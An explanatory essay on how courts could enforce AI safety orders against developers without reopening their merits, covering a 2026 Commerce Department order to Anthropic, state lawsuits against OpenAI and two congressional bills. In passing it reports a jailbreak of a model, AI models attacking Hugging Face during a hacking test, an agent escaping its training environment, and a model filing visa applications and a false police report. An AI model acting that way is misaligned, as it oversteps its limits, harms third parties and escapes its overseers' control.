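# Enforcing Binding Safety Orders Against AI Developers Without Reopening Their Merits

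## Safety orders, enforcement and merits: the basic ideas

A safety order is a binding instruction from a public body that requires a named company to do something, or stop doing it, to reduce a danger. If the company develops artificial intelligence, the order may require it to suspend a model, block certain users from the model or halt training. Some companies will think the order is mistaken and disobey it. Enforcement means making them obey, and it raises the old legal problem of how far a company may reargue the order at that stage.

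Suppose an agency tests a chatbot and concludes that it can guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's computer network. On Monday the agency orders the developer to suspend the model by noon on Wednesday. The developer's engineers study the tests and think they were badly designed, because the mock hospital used passwords that no real hospital would use. On Thursday the model is still running. The agency's lawyers take the order and a log of the model answering questions that morning to court, and ask the judge to make the company switch it off. The company's lawyer has brought an expert on hospital networks who is prepared to testify for two days that the order was a mistake, and the judge has to decide whether to hear the testimony.

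### Issuing, reviewing and enforcing

The agency in this story is the issuer, because it decided that an order was necessary and made one. The judge on Thursday is the enforcer, who compels obedience. A reviewer is a body that can set the order aside because it is wrong or unlawful. The story has no reviewer yet; the developer could have gone to one on Tuesday but did not. Enforcement often takes two bodies, one to bring the case (in the United States, usually the Attorney General) and a court to decide it.

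The same body can do more than one of these jobs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, would have the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders and hear the developer's first challenge to them. The federal district court in Washington would then review final orders in one kind of case and enforce them in another. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also only a bill, would give more of the jobs to one official. The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order, rule on the company's petition to reconsider it and, after a hearing, set the penalty for disobeying it. A federal appeals court could review the order, and the Attorney General could also sue. A judge who orders a party to stop doing something can likewise modify the order later and punish the party for ignoring it, subject to appeal.

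A body's name is therefore a poor guide to what it may decide. A court that both reviews and enforces safety orders has a different task in each kind of case. If a developer brings expert evidence to the wrong kind, the court may not consider it.

### Merits, validity and compliance

The merits of a safety order concern whether the danger was real and whether the measure fitted it. The expert's complaint about the passwords is about the merits. Validity depends on whether the issuer had legal power to make the order and followed the required procedure. If the law requires the agency to give written reasons and it gave none, the order's validity is in doubt, however dangerous the model may be. Compliance means doing what the order requires. If the developer had closed its public website on Wednesday but left business customers connected to the model through a programming interface, the dispute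 would be about compliance.

Whether an agency followed the steps the law requires is a separate question from whether it judged a danger correctly. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* explains that in England and Wales, a judge conducting judicial review looks at how a public body reached its decision and will not substitute their own view of the correct answer. If the judge finds the decision unlawful, the body may be able to make the same decision again lawfully. For example, a developer that wins because the agency gave no reasons for its order could receive an identical order a week later with reasons attached.

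American law draws the line less clearly. The United States Code's *Judicial Review* (2019) chapter lists the grounds on which a federal court sets aside an agency's decision. The chapter comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies act. The grounds include lack of power and failure to follow procedure. They also include decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" and, in certain cases decided on the record of an agency hearing, findings without substantial evidence. A judge cannot apply those last two tests without looking at what the agency knew and how it reasoned. The point about the passwords could therefore be raised again, as an argument that no reasonable agency would have relied on such a test. So an American statute that bars argument about an order's "validity" probably bars much of the argument about its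 merits too.

Lawyers also use "merits" in a wider sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025) explains the merits of a claim as the substantive legal issues in the case. When a company sues to overturn an order, those issues include the agency's powers. A report that a court "reached the merits" may therefore mean only that the court ruled on whether the order was valid, not on whether the model was dangerous.

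### What a safety order is not

A general rule tells a whole class of companies how to behave from now on. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would make a rule requiring every company within its scope to keep the technical means of shutting its systems down. After an incident, the Secretary could order one company to use those means, and only that instruction would be a safety order. The legal categories are somewhat broader. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, defines a rule as a statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect", so a rule may in principle apply to a single company. It defines an order as an agency's final disposition of any matter other than rule making, which includes many decisions unrelated to safety.

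That definition of an order also includes licensing, which includes attaching conditions to a licence. In practice, a company under a licence condition needs permission to operate and can lose it, whereas a company under a safety order was free to run its model until it received the order. The federal government has so far declined to license AI models. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treats that clause as the most important in the document. Illinois has moved somewhat closer to licensing. According to a summary of the main frontier AI laws by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, a large developer will need a current disclosure statement on file with the state to operate a frontier model there from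 January 2027, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without one.

The law distinguishes recommendations from binding orders more clearly than news coverage does. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private body that assesses whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. The IVO would recommend corrective actions, and the developer would have fourteen days to describe in writing what it had done or planned to do about them. The developer could be penalized for not replying, but the IVO could not order it to shut the model down. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order a shutdown.

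A company can abandon a voluntary commitment whenever it wants, unless a law enforces it. The June executive order set up voluntary government testing of models before release, and Just Security's commentary objects that such a scheme can't restrain a developer that is reckless or changes its mind. California's SB 53 makes some commitments binding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and METR puts the fine for breaking one's own framework at up to $1 million per violation. Such a framework still isn't a safety order, because the developer wrote it and no official has looked at a particular model and told the company to stop.

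### Stays, injunctions, penalties and contempt

On Tuesday, the developer in the hospital case could have asked a reviewer for a stay, which suspends an order during review. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency may postpone the effect of its own action, and a reviewing court may do so to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury. With a stay, the developer could have run the model on Thursday without breaching the order, and the agency's lawyers would have had nothing to enforce. But the reviewer would have had to grant the stay. A lawsuit would not by itself suspend an order under the FRONTIER Act, nor would a petition for reconsideration under the AI Kill Switch Act.

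The agency's lawyers want an injunction on Thursday. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, defines an injunction as a court order directing a person or entity to do something or stop doing it, and gives the example of a judge who stops a builder from tearing down a historic landmark. An injunction may last a few days in an emergency, until the case is over, or permanently. It is directed at the people who have to obey it, whereas a stay acts on the order under challenge.

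In the United States, a party seeking a temporary injunction must ordinarily show that it is likely to win, that money could not repair the harm, that refusing the injunction would do more harm than granting it, and that an injunction would not be against the public interest. In the hospital case, comparing the harms would make the judge revisit the agency's tests. A legislature that wants enforcement without a second trial of the merits therefore has to change the ordinary test for injunctions as well as limit what the company may argue in its defence.

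A civil penalty, as defined in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 101-410* (1990), is a sum that federal law fixes or caps, and that an agency assesses or enforces through its own proceedings or a civil case in federal court. It needs no criminal conviction and, unlike damages, does not depend on what a victim lost. Penalties for breaching an order usually grow the longer the breach lasts. The FRONTIER Act caps penalties at $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, so a developer that defied an order for a week could owe $70 million.

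Contempt of court is disobedience to a court. The developer that ignored the agency on Wednesday was not in contempt, because no court had yet ordered it to do anything. Once the judge grants the injunction, the developer disobeys the court if it leaves the model on. The Congressional Research Service describes civil contempt as a way to force compliance or to compensate whoever the disobedience harmed, and a court can fine or jail a person until they comply. Criminal contempt punishes disobedience, and it normally requires a prosecution and a trial if the disobedience happened outside the courtroom.

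Showing that a court order was legally wrong is a weak defence to contempt. In April 2025 a federal judge in Washington found probable cause that government officials had committed criminal contempt by breaching a temporary order, even though the Supreme Court had by then vacated that order for a legal defect. The judge reasoned that people must obey a court's order, however erroneous, until a court reverses it. The government appealed. Agency orders do not automatically have the same protection, so the judge in the hospital case has to decide what to do about the expert.

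### Why the question arises now

Enforcing safety orders was a mostly hypothetical problem for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, until 2026, because the laws aimed at them mainly required documentation. METR's summary, updated in July 2026, covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice. The state laws mainly require developers to publish frameworks, report on new models and promptly disclose serious incidents. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit of whether the developer followed its procedures, but not of whether its models are safe. The European rules cover testing and security more fully, but the EU's AI Office gained power to enforce them only in August 2026. US federal testing before release was voluntary. In June 2026, Anthropic received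 the government order described in the next section, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* linked that attack to the AI Kill Switch Act, which its sponsors announced on July 23. Members introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Either bill would let an official order a company to stop running a model, and the order would have to be enforced if the company refused.

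If the judge hears the expert, the model runs for at least two more days, and every later developer learns that ignoring an order gets them a second hearing on it. If the judge refuses, the company may lose its product and its customers may lose their service because of an order that the agency had no power to make. The Administrative Procedure Act favors the company by default. It lets a court review an agency's action in the case brought to enforce it, unless the law has already provided a "prior, adequate, and exclusive opportunity for judicial review". The FRONTIER Act would instead bar any re-examination of a final order's validity in an enforcement case. How can a body other than the issuer make a developer obey a safety order without deciding again whether the order was right, and what chance to contest the order must the developer have had elsewhere?

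## Orders to stop or restrict AI models in 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models. The order was much like the one in the hospital example, and Anthropic obeyed by switching both models off for everyone. In the autumn, Florida and California asked judges to restrict OpenAI, and the White House told all AI companies to report security incidents. None of these episodes required a court to enforce a safety order against a developer that refused it, so they are more useful for understanding why companies obey than for predicting the effects of a refusal.

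### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos 5 with added safeguards so that the public could use it, as a law firm explains on Mondaq. President Trump's executive order, signed a week earlier, allowed up to 30 days for voluntary testing, as Prairie Public reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards. Commerce Department agencies had approved the model for launch, according to people close to the matter quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

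Researchers at Amazon then reported a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which could make Fable reveal security weaknesses in software. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon took the finding to Anthropic first. On June 12 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with US officials, though The Irish Times reported that his concerns were about frontier models in general.

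The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In its public statement, Anthropic mentions no earlier request and calls the episode a misunderstanding. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable.

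The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. A person close to the company told reporters that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and received no detailed explanation beforehand. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had used these letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor sales to China, but the breadth of this order was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could use either model.

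The order's terms allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals in the United States and cut off Americans abroad. Anthropic concluded that it could be sure of complying only by disabling the models for all its customers. An order that a company cannot carry out as written is also hard to enforce, but Commerce avoided that problem because Anthropic did more than the order required. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship.

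Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak exposed a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It said the government had given only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its faults. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also objected to the process, saying the government should have the power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with fair and transparent procedures. Most of these objections concerned the merits of the order, and Anthropic made them publicly while obeying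 it.

### The power behind the order

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two sources of authority cited in Lutnick's letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

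Neither fits the order well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world. A more basic question is whether someone who types a question into a chatbot and reads the reply has received an export at all. Export law covers the release of "technology", which probably includes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but customers never receive the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software on someone else's servers is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply Commerce could make, that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay finds this weak because the regulations already exclude ordinary compiled software from the rule on releases to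 foreigners inside the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework "facially plausible", partly because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building hacking tools, might themselves be controlled technology. That theory supports a ban on certain answers more readily than a ban on all foreign users. To justify the wider ban, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

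### Whether a court could have reviewed it

A company that thinks a federal agency has acted unlawfully can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. But the relevant section of the 2018 export control Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on rule making, hearings and judicial review, with two exceptions. Anthropic therefore could not have asked a judge to find the order arbitrary and capricious, which would have been the natural way to introduce the evidence about the jailbreak.

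Theremaining option is ultra vires review, in which a court asks only whether an agency acted beyond its powers. A case in the federal appeals court in Washington shows that this offers challengers little. Commerce had put Changji Esquel, a textile company in China's Xinjiang region, on a list of foreign businesses that generally may not receive American exports, after concluding that the company used forced labour. Changji denied this and argued that the Act did not allow Commerce to list a company over human rights. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) set out three conditions a challenger must meet: the statute rules out review only by implication, there is no other procedure for review, and the agency has plainly broken a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary misreading of the statute does not qualify. Katsas repeated an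 earlier court's description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", and Changji did not get its injunction.

Katsas relied on an opinion Judge Millett (2022) wrote for the same court eleven days earlier, in a case FedEx brought. Under that ruling, the strict test applies even where Congress has removed only the ordinary form of review, and judges owe the government extra deference when it interprets national security statutes.

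Anthropic would have found this precedent hard to overcome. Much of the criticism of the June letter rests on Commerce's own regulations, such as their definition of a release and their list of countries, and the court in the Changji case doubted that breaking a regulation can count as acting ultra vires. The Act also has a catch-all clause that lets the Secretary take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit, and the court relied on it against Changji. Anthropic's best argument would probably have been that Congress gave Commerce power over exports and that answering a question is not an export. It could have cited the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 to give Commerce power over remote access. But Changji also cited a pending bill, and the court gave it no weight.

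A constitutional claim was also possible. Changji had made a due process claim, but it was not part of the appeal. A court could have heard a statutory challenge to the June order and asked whether Commerce had flagrantly exceeded its powers, but it would have had no reason to decide whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did, on June 23, in the federal trial court in Washington, where the Changji ruling is binding. Legion makes software for litigators and employs developers in Canada, who had lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. It asked for a preliminary injunction and argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion describing the harm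 as "immediate, irreparable and existential". Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, so there was no longer an order for the court to block.

### How access returned

Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington on the first weekend, and a US official told reporters that fixing the jailbreak could end the standoff. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence but kept the controls on Fable 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic announced it would begin restoring access the next day. Fable 5's customers had been without the model for more than two weeks.

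In his last letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The June order had not covered future models. In a post quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fable 5 had needed the government's approval for those two weeks, despite the executive order's clause against mandatory licensing.

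Commerce had issued the order and could grant exceptions or lift it. It would also have been the first to act if Anthropic had disobeyed, since exporting without a required licence can bring civil and criminal penalties. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

Anthropic appears to have shut the models down because it was legally ordered to. Legion's complaint states that the company complied "under threat of enforcement consequences", and if Sacks is right, it refused an informal request but complied within hours once the request became an order. Getting the models back, however, depended on satisfying the officials themselves, because there was no published standard to meet. Rozenshtein describes the letter as "standardless". Anthropic was also fighting the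 Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the two disputes, although the administration maintained that they were unrelated. Anthropic therefore had good reason to negotiate, especially since the only lawsuit open to it was likely to fail.

That month, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without any reported order. It first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen the Commerce Department act against a competitor in a single evening. A clause in the FRONTIER Act would bar the federal government from taking this kind of action except through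 the bill's own procedures.

### Florida and California go to court first

Two states have since tried to restrict a developer through lawsuits, which bind the developer only if a judge issues an order. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026, after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge there found no federal jurisdiction and sent it back, as Mealey's reported in September in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

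On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. His boldest request would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he also wants the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, collecting young children's data without notice, misstating the product's safety, presenting it as having human qualities, and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

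Much of Uthmeier's evidence came from OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* gives the fullest account. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had said that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models unless it could make an extremely strong case that they would stay under human control. Uthmeier's lawyers wrote that the defendants had asked the government "to tie them to the mast" and that Florida was answering their call. These statements help show that the danger is real, but they do less to show that Florida's remedy fits it, because OpenAI's leaders were mostly asking for rules that would bind the whole industry.

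On the Friday before Florida filed its motion, OpenAI reported that training of its most capable models remained paused, after an AI agent had found a gap in its isolated training environment and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI itself decided to end the pause on October 1. Florida's motion would give a third party the power to decide when training may continue. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported that the decision on the request was up to the judge, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General filed motion for temporary injunction against OpenAI* lists the motion as under deliberation.

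If the judge grants the injunction, OpenAI will have to obey or risk contempt, and a higher state court could review the decision. The injunction may not reach beyond Florida, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. The consumer-protection provision that Florida relies on makes an injunction effective "throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that an order would have force elsewhere.

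California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. It was the first suit by a state over such attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta's office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). Bonta describes the attack as one of at least 80 incidents. The legal claims are public nuisance and breach of the state's unfair competition law, partly because OpenAI allegedly misled the public about how carefully it tested.

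Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test and develop its models safely. He also wants it to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court had tested the allegations when The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* described the case in November.

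If any eventual order is vague, the merits will come up again in a later enforcement case, even after a court has decided them. Compliance with an order to switch off Fable 5 would be easy to check. An order to test models safely would leave open the most contested question, what safe testing is, and the judge would have to hear evidence on it if California later accused OpenAI of disobeying the order.

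California says it has already had trouble getting OpenAI to comply with a much smaller demand. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena for information later that month. The complaint accuses the company of answering with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If Bonta is right, a developer can resist a state's legal demands for weeks without openly refusing, by sending less than the state asked for.

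### The federal demand to report incidents

In October 2026 the White House, through the Super Intelligence Force, made a demand of the whole AI industry. The president created the force to coordinate AI policy, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Anthropic had just told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of the applications, and its systems were not harmed. Claude had also sent police in Philadelphia a false report of a killing.

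The task force declared that AI companies have a national security duty to promptly disclose incidents involving their models and repair the damage. It demanded "immediate and full transparency" from Anthropic in particular, and redress for those affected, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report based on reporting by the news site Axios. The task force said it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs. But Axios found no enforcement mechanism or penalty in the statement, as UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* also notes.

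There is therefore no known penalty for ignoring the demand itself. Calling a duty mandatory does not give a court power to enforce it, and unless a statute supports this one, the Attorney General would have no basis for going to court. An incident might still break another law, such as a state's reporting rules, and the task force did say that it expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. Otherwise, the pressure to comply comes from the government's other powers over developers, and after June every developer knew that Commerce could restrict a model the same day.

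The rules for releasing models were also unclear. In October, Conner (2026) described the administration's approach in *The Many Open Questions* as a "de facto" licensing system. Conner noted that the government had still not published the underlying framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A developer that wanted to challenge a decision under that framework would first have to find out what it required.

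## How two bills in the US Congress would enforce emergency orders

Two bills from July 2026 would create statutes specifically for orders like the one Anthropic received. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model in an emergency. Section 8 specifies who may challenge the order, when they may do so, and what a judge must do if the developer disobeys it. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a comparable power, but it is much shorter and leaves most questions about enforcement open.

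### When the Commerce Secretary could act

The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to find that a developer's work on a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the Act lists, such as the model helping someone build a biological or cyber weapon in ways that are not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

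The word "imminent" is less restrictive than it seems, because the bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". A Secretary could argue that a model already in use presents its risk now, even if no one is known to be planning an attack. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI models, seems to expect a narrower reading. It welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

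The power would apply to any developer, whatever its revenue, that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would cover training and internal use as well as release. The Secretary could limit a restriction to certain users, purposes or channels, or allow the model to run only with specified safeguards. An order could therefore target the dangerous use of a model, whereas the June order targeted users by nationality.

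Anthropic's main objection in June would have only partly succeeded under these definitions. The minor software flaws it described would be hard to connect to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Its point that other public models could find the same flaws would have helped it less, because the bill excludes publicly accessible information only if it is available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model".

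The 72-hour referral from an independent verification organization (IVO) could start the process, but the Secretary could ignore a referral or act without one. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an IVO. The emergency power has no delayed start date, but developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one was licensed, so early orders would probably rely on the government's own evidence.

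### The provisional order, the hearing and the final order

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally get notice beforehand and a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the Secretary thinks the danger is too imminent to wait, the Secretary could issue the order without notice, but would have to explain why in writing and promptly afterwards give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

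The order takes effect when the Secretary serves it on the developer. It must describe the danger with "reasonable particularity", set a timeline for compliance and state the criteria for lifting the order. It must also describe any correction that would remove the danger. A developer under this bill would therefore know what it had to do to get its model back, which Anthropic did not know in June.

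Other provisions address ways of evading an order. The order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, as well as anyone else who knows of it and helps to breach it, which could include a cloud company that keeps hosting the model. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained "in substantial part" on its outputs. A developer therefore could not comply by fine-tuning the model slightly and releasing it under a new name. When judging compliance, however, it could be hard to decide whether a new model derives enough from the old one to be covered.

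Within ten days of receiving a provisional order, the developer may apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses hears the case, and the Secretary must decide it within 30 days of the application. The developer gets all the information on which the Secretary relied, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a term the bill does not define. The developer in the hospital case should bring its expert on passwords to this hearing. It is the only stage at which section 8 expressly requires the government to prove its case on the merits, although the Secretary, who issued the order, also decides whether the government has done so.

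The Secretary may replace the provisional order with a final one only while the provisional order is in force, and only after deciding the hearing or after the ten days pass without an application. The Secretary must make a full written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the department has published testing methods relevant to the danger, the Secretary must also apply them and attach the results.

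A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, by making a new finding based on the facts at the time of renewal. The developer has no right to a new hearing before a renewal. It can ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order. The Secretary must answer within 14 days but may summarily reject a repeat request that is based on nothing new.

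### How long the developer could wait for a court

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0, and both sides use all the time the bill gives them. The developer then reaches a court on this timetable:

| Day | Step under the FRONTIER Act | What a court could consider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which binds at once | Certain constitutional claims only |
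| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing on the last possible day | Certain constitutional claims only |
| 40 | The Secretary decides the hearing on the last possible day | Certain constitutional claims only, until a final order |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has already replaced it | Both orders, once the Secretary has issued the final one |
| 55 | The court must have set a schedule, if the developer sued on day 45 | Both orders |
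| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it | Any renewal, as a new final order |

The developer could thus spend about 45 days under the order before any court could consider whether the Secretary had followed the statute or had good evidence. It could shorten the wait by applying for a hearing at once, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary decides the hearing, if that day comes before day 45. A developer that applied on day 0 would have a decision by day 30, and the Secretary would then have until day 37 at the latest to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

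A developer could also skip the hearing, since section 8 does not require one before going to court. The Secretary could then issue a final order, which a court could review, soon after day 10, but could also wait until day 45. The developer would therefore give up its right to see the government's evidence early and might not reach a judge any sooner.

If a developer has applied for a hearing and the Secretary has not decided it by day 45, the provisional order lapses and the Secretary cannot issue a final one. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

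If the provisional order ends without a final order, however, the developer may never get a court to review it, because the bill bars every court from reviewing one "before a final order has been issued". Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could impose and lift an order as long as the 18-day controls on Fable 5 before the developer could bring an ordinary legal challenge. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not a provisional order that lapsed, so the public might not hear of it. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

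The exception for constitutional claims is narrow. It preserves a claim that section 8 itself, or "the structure or authority of the Secretary" under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could argue on day 1 that Congress may not bar it from court for 45 days, and could probably do so outside Washington, because the exception refers to any court of the United States. A developer that accepted the statute but believed the Secretary had singled it out for its political views would be in a weaker position, because it would have to present its complaint as a challenge to section 8, and a judge might decide that it was really challenging the order.

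The office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, published a *Section-by-Section Summary* with the July text. The summary describes the hearing and "exclusive judicial review" in Washington, but does not mention that this review is available only after a final order.

### Why a stay would be hard to get

After the final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, the only court that could review it. The judge would have to expedite the case and set a schedule within ten days of filing, but would have no deadline for deciding it, so a 90-day order could lapse before the ruling. If the Secretary renewed the order, the developer could also challenge the renewal and the new finding behind it.

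Suing does not suspend the order "unless the district court orders otherwise", and the next clause lets the court "set aside, limit, suspend, or stay" a final order only if it determines that the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The test for a short pause is therefore the same as the test for striking the order down. Judges often pause an order while considering it when a party has a strong case and faces serious harm, and the first clause alone would seem to allow that. Under the second clause, however, a developer that was losing customers every day and had raised serious doubts about the government's evidence would have no right to a stay until the judge had concluded that the order was unlawful.

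A judge might soften this by reaching a quick, tentative conclusion and treating it as a determination. The government would answer that Congress chose the word "determines", not "finds likely". On the government's reading, a developer could hope for a fast judgment but not temporary relief, and would have to obey the order while it waited.

### What happens if the developer refuses

The Attorney General could sue before an order becomes final, because Section 8 uses "emergency order" for both provisional and final orders. The Attorney General could bring the case in the same Washington court to enforce the order, collect a penalty or do both. If the government shows that someone has violated the order or is about to, the court "shall issue" an injunction or another order requiring compliance.

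The government would not have to show irreparable harm or that other legal remedies would be inadequate. The clause does not mention the balance of harms or the public interest, which are also part of the usual test for an injunction, but "shall" leaves the judge little room to refuse on the ground that an injunction would do more harm than good. In the hospital case, the log showing that the model was still answering questions on Thursday morning would probably be enough for an injunction.

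The developer's defences are also limited, because the validity of a final order "may not be reexamined" in a case brought under the enforcement subsection. The clause has no exception for a developer that never asked for review, although the word "reexamined" might suggest that a court had already examined the order once. The clause also doesn't require the enforcement judge to wait for a pending review case, so one judge of the Washington court could order a developer to comply, at the Attorney General's request, while another judge was still hearing the developer's challenge to the same final order.

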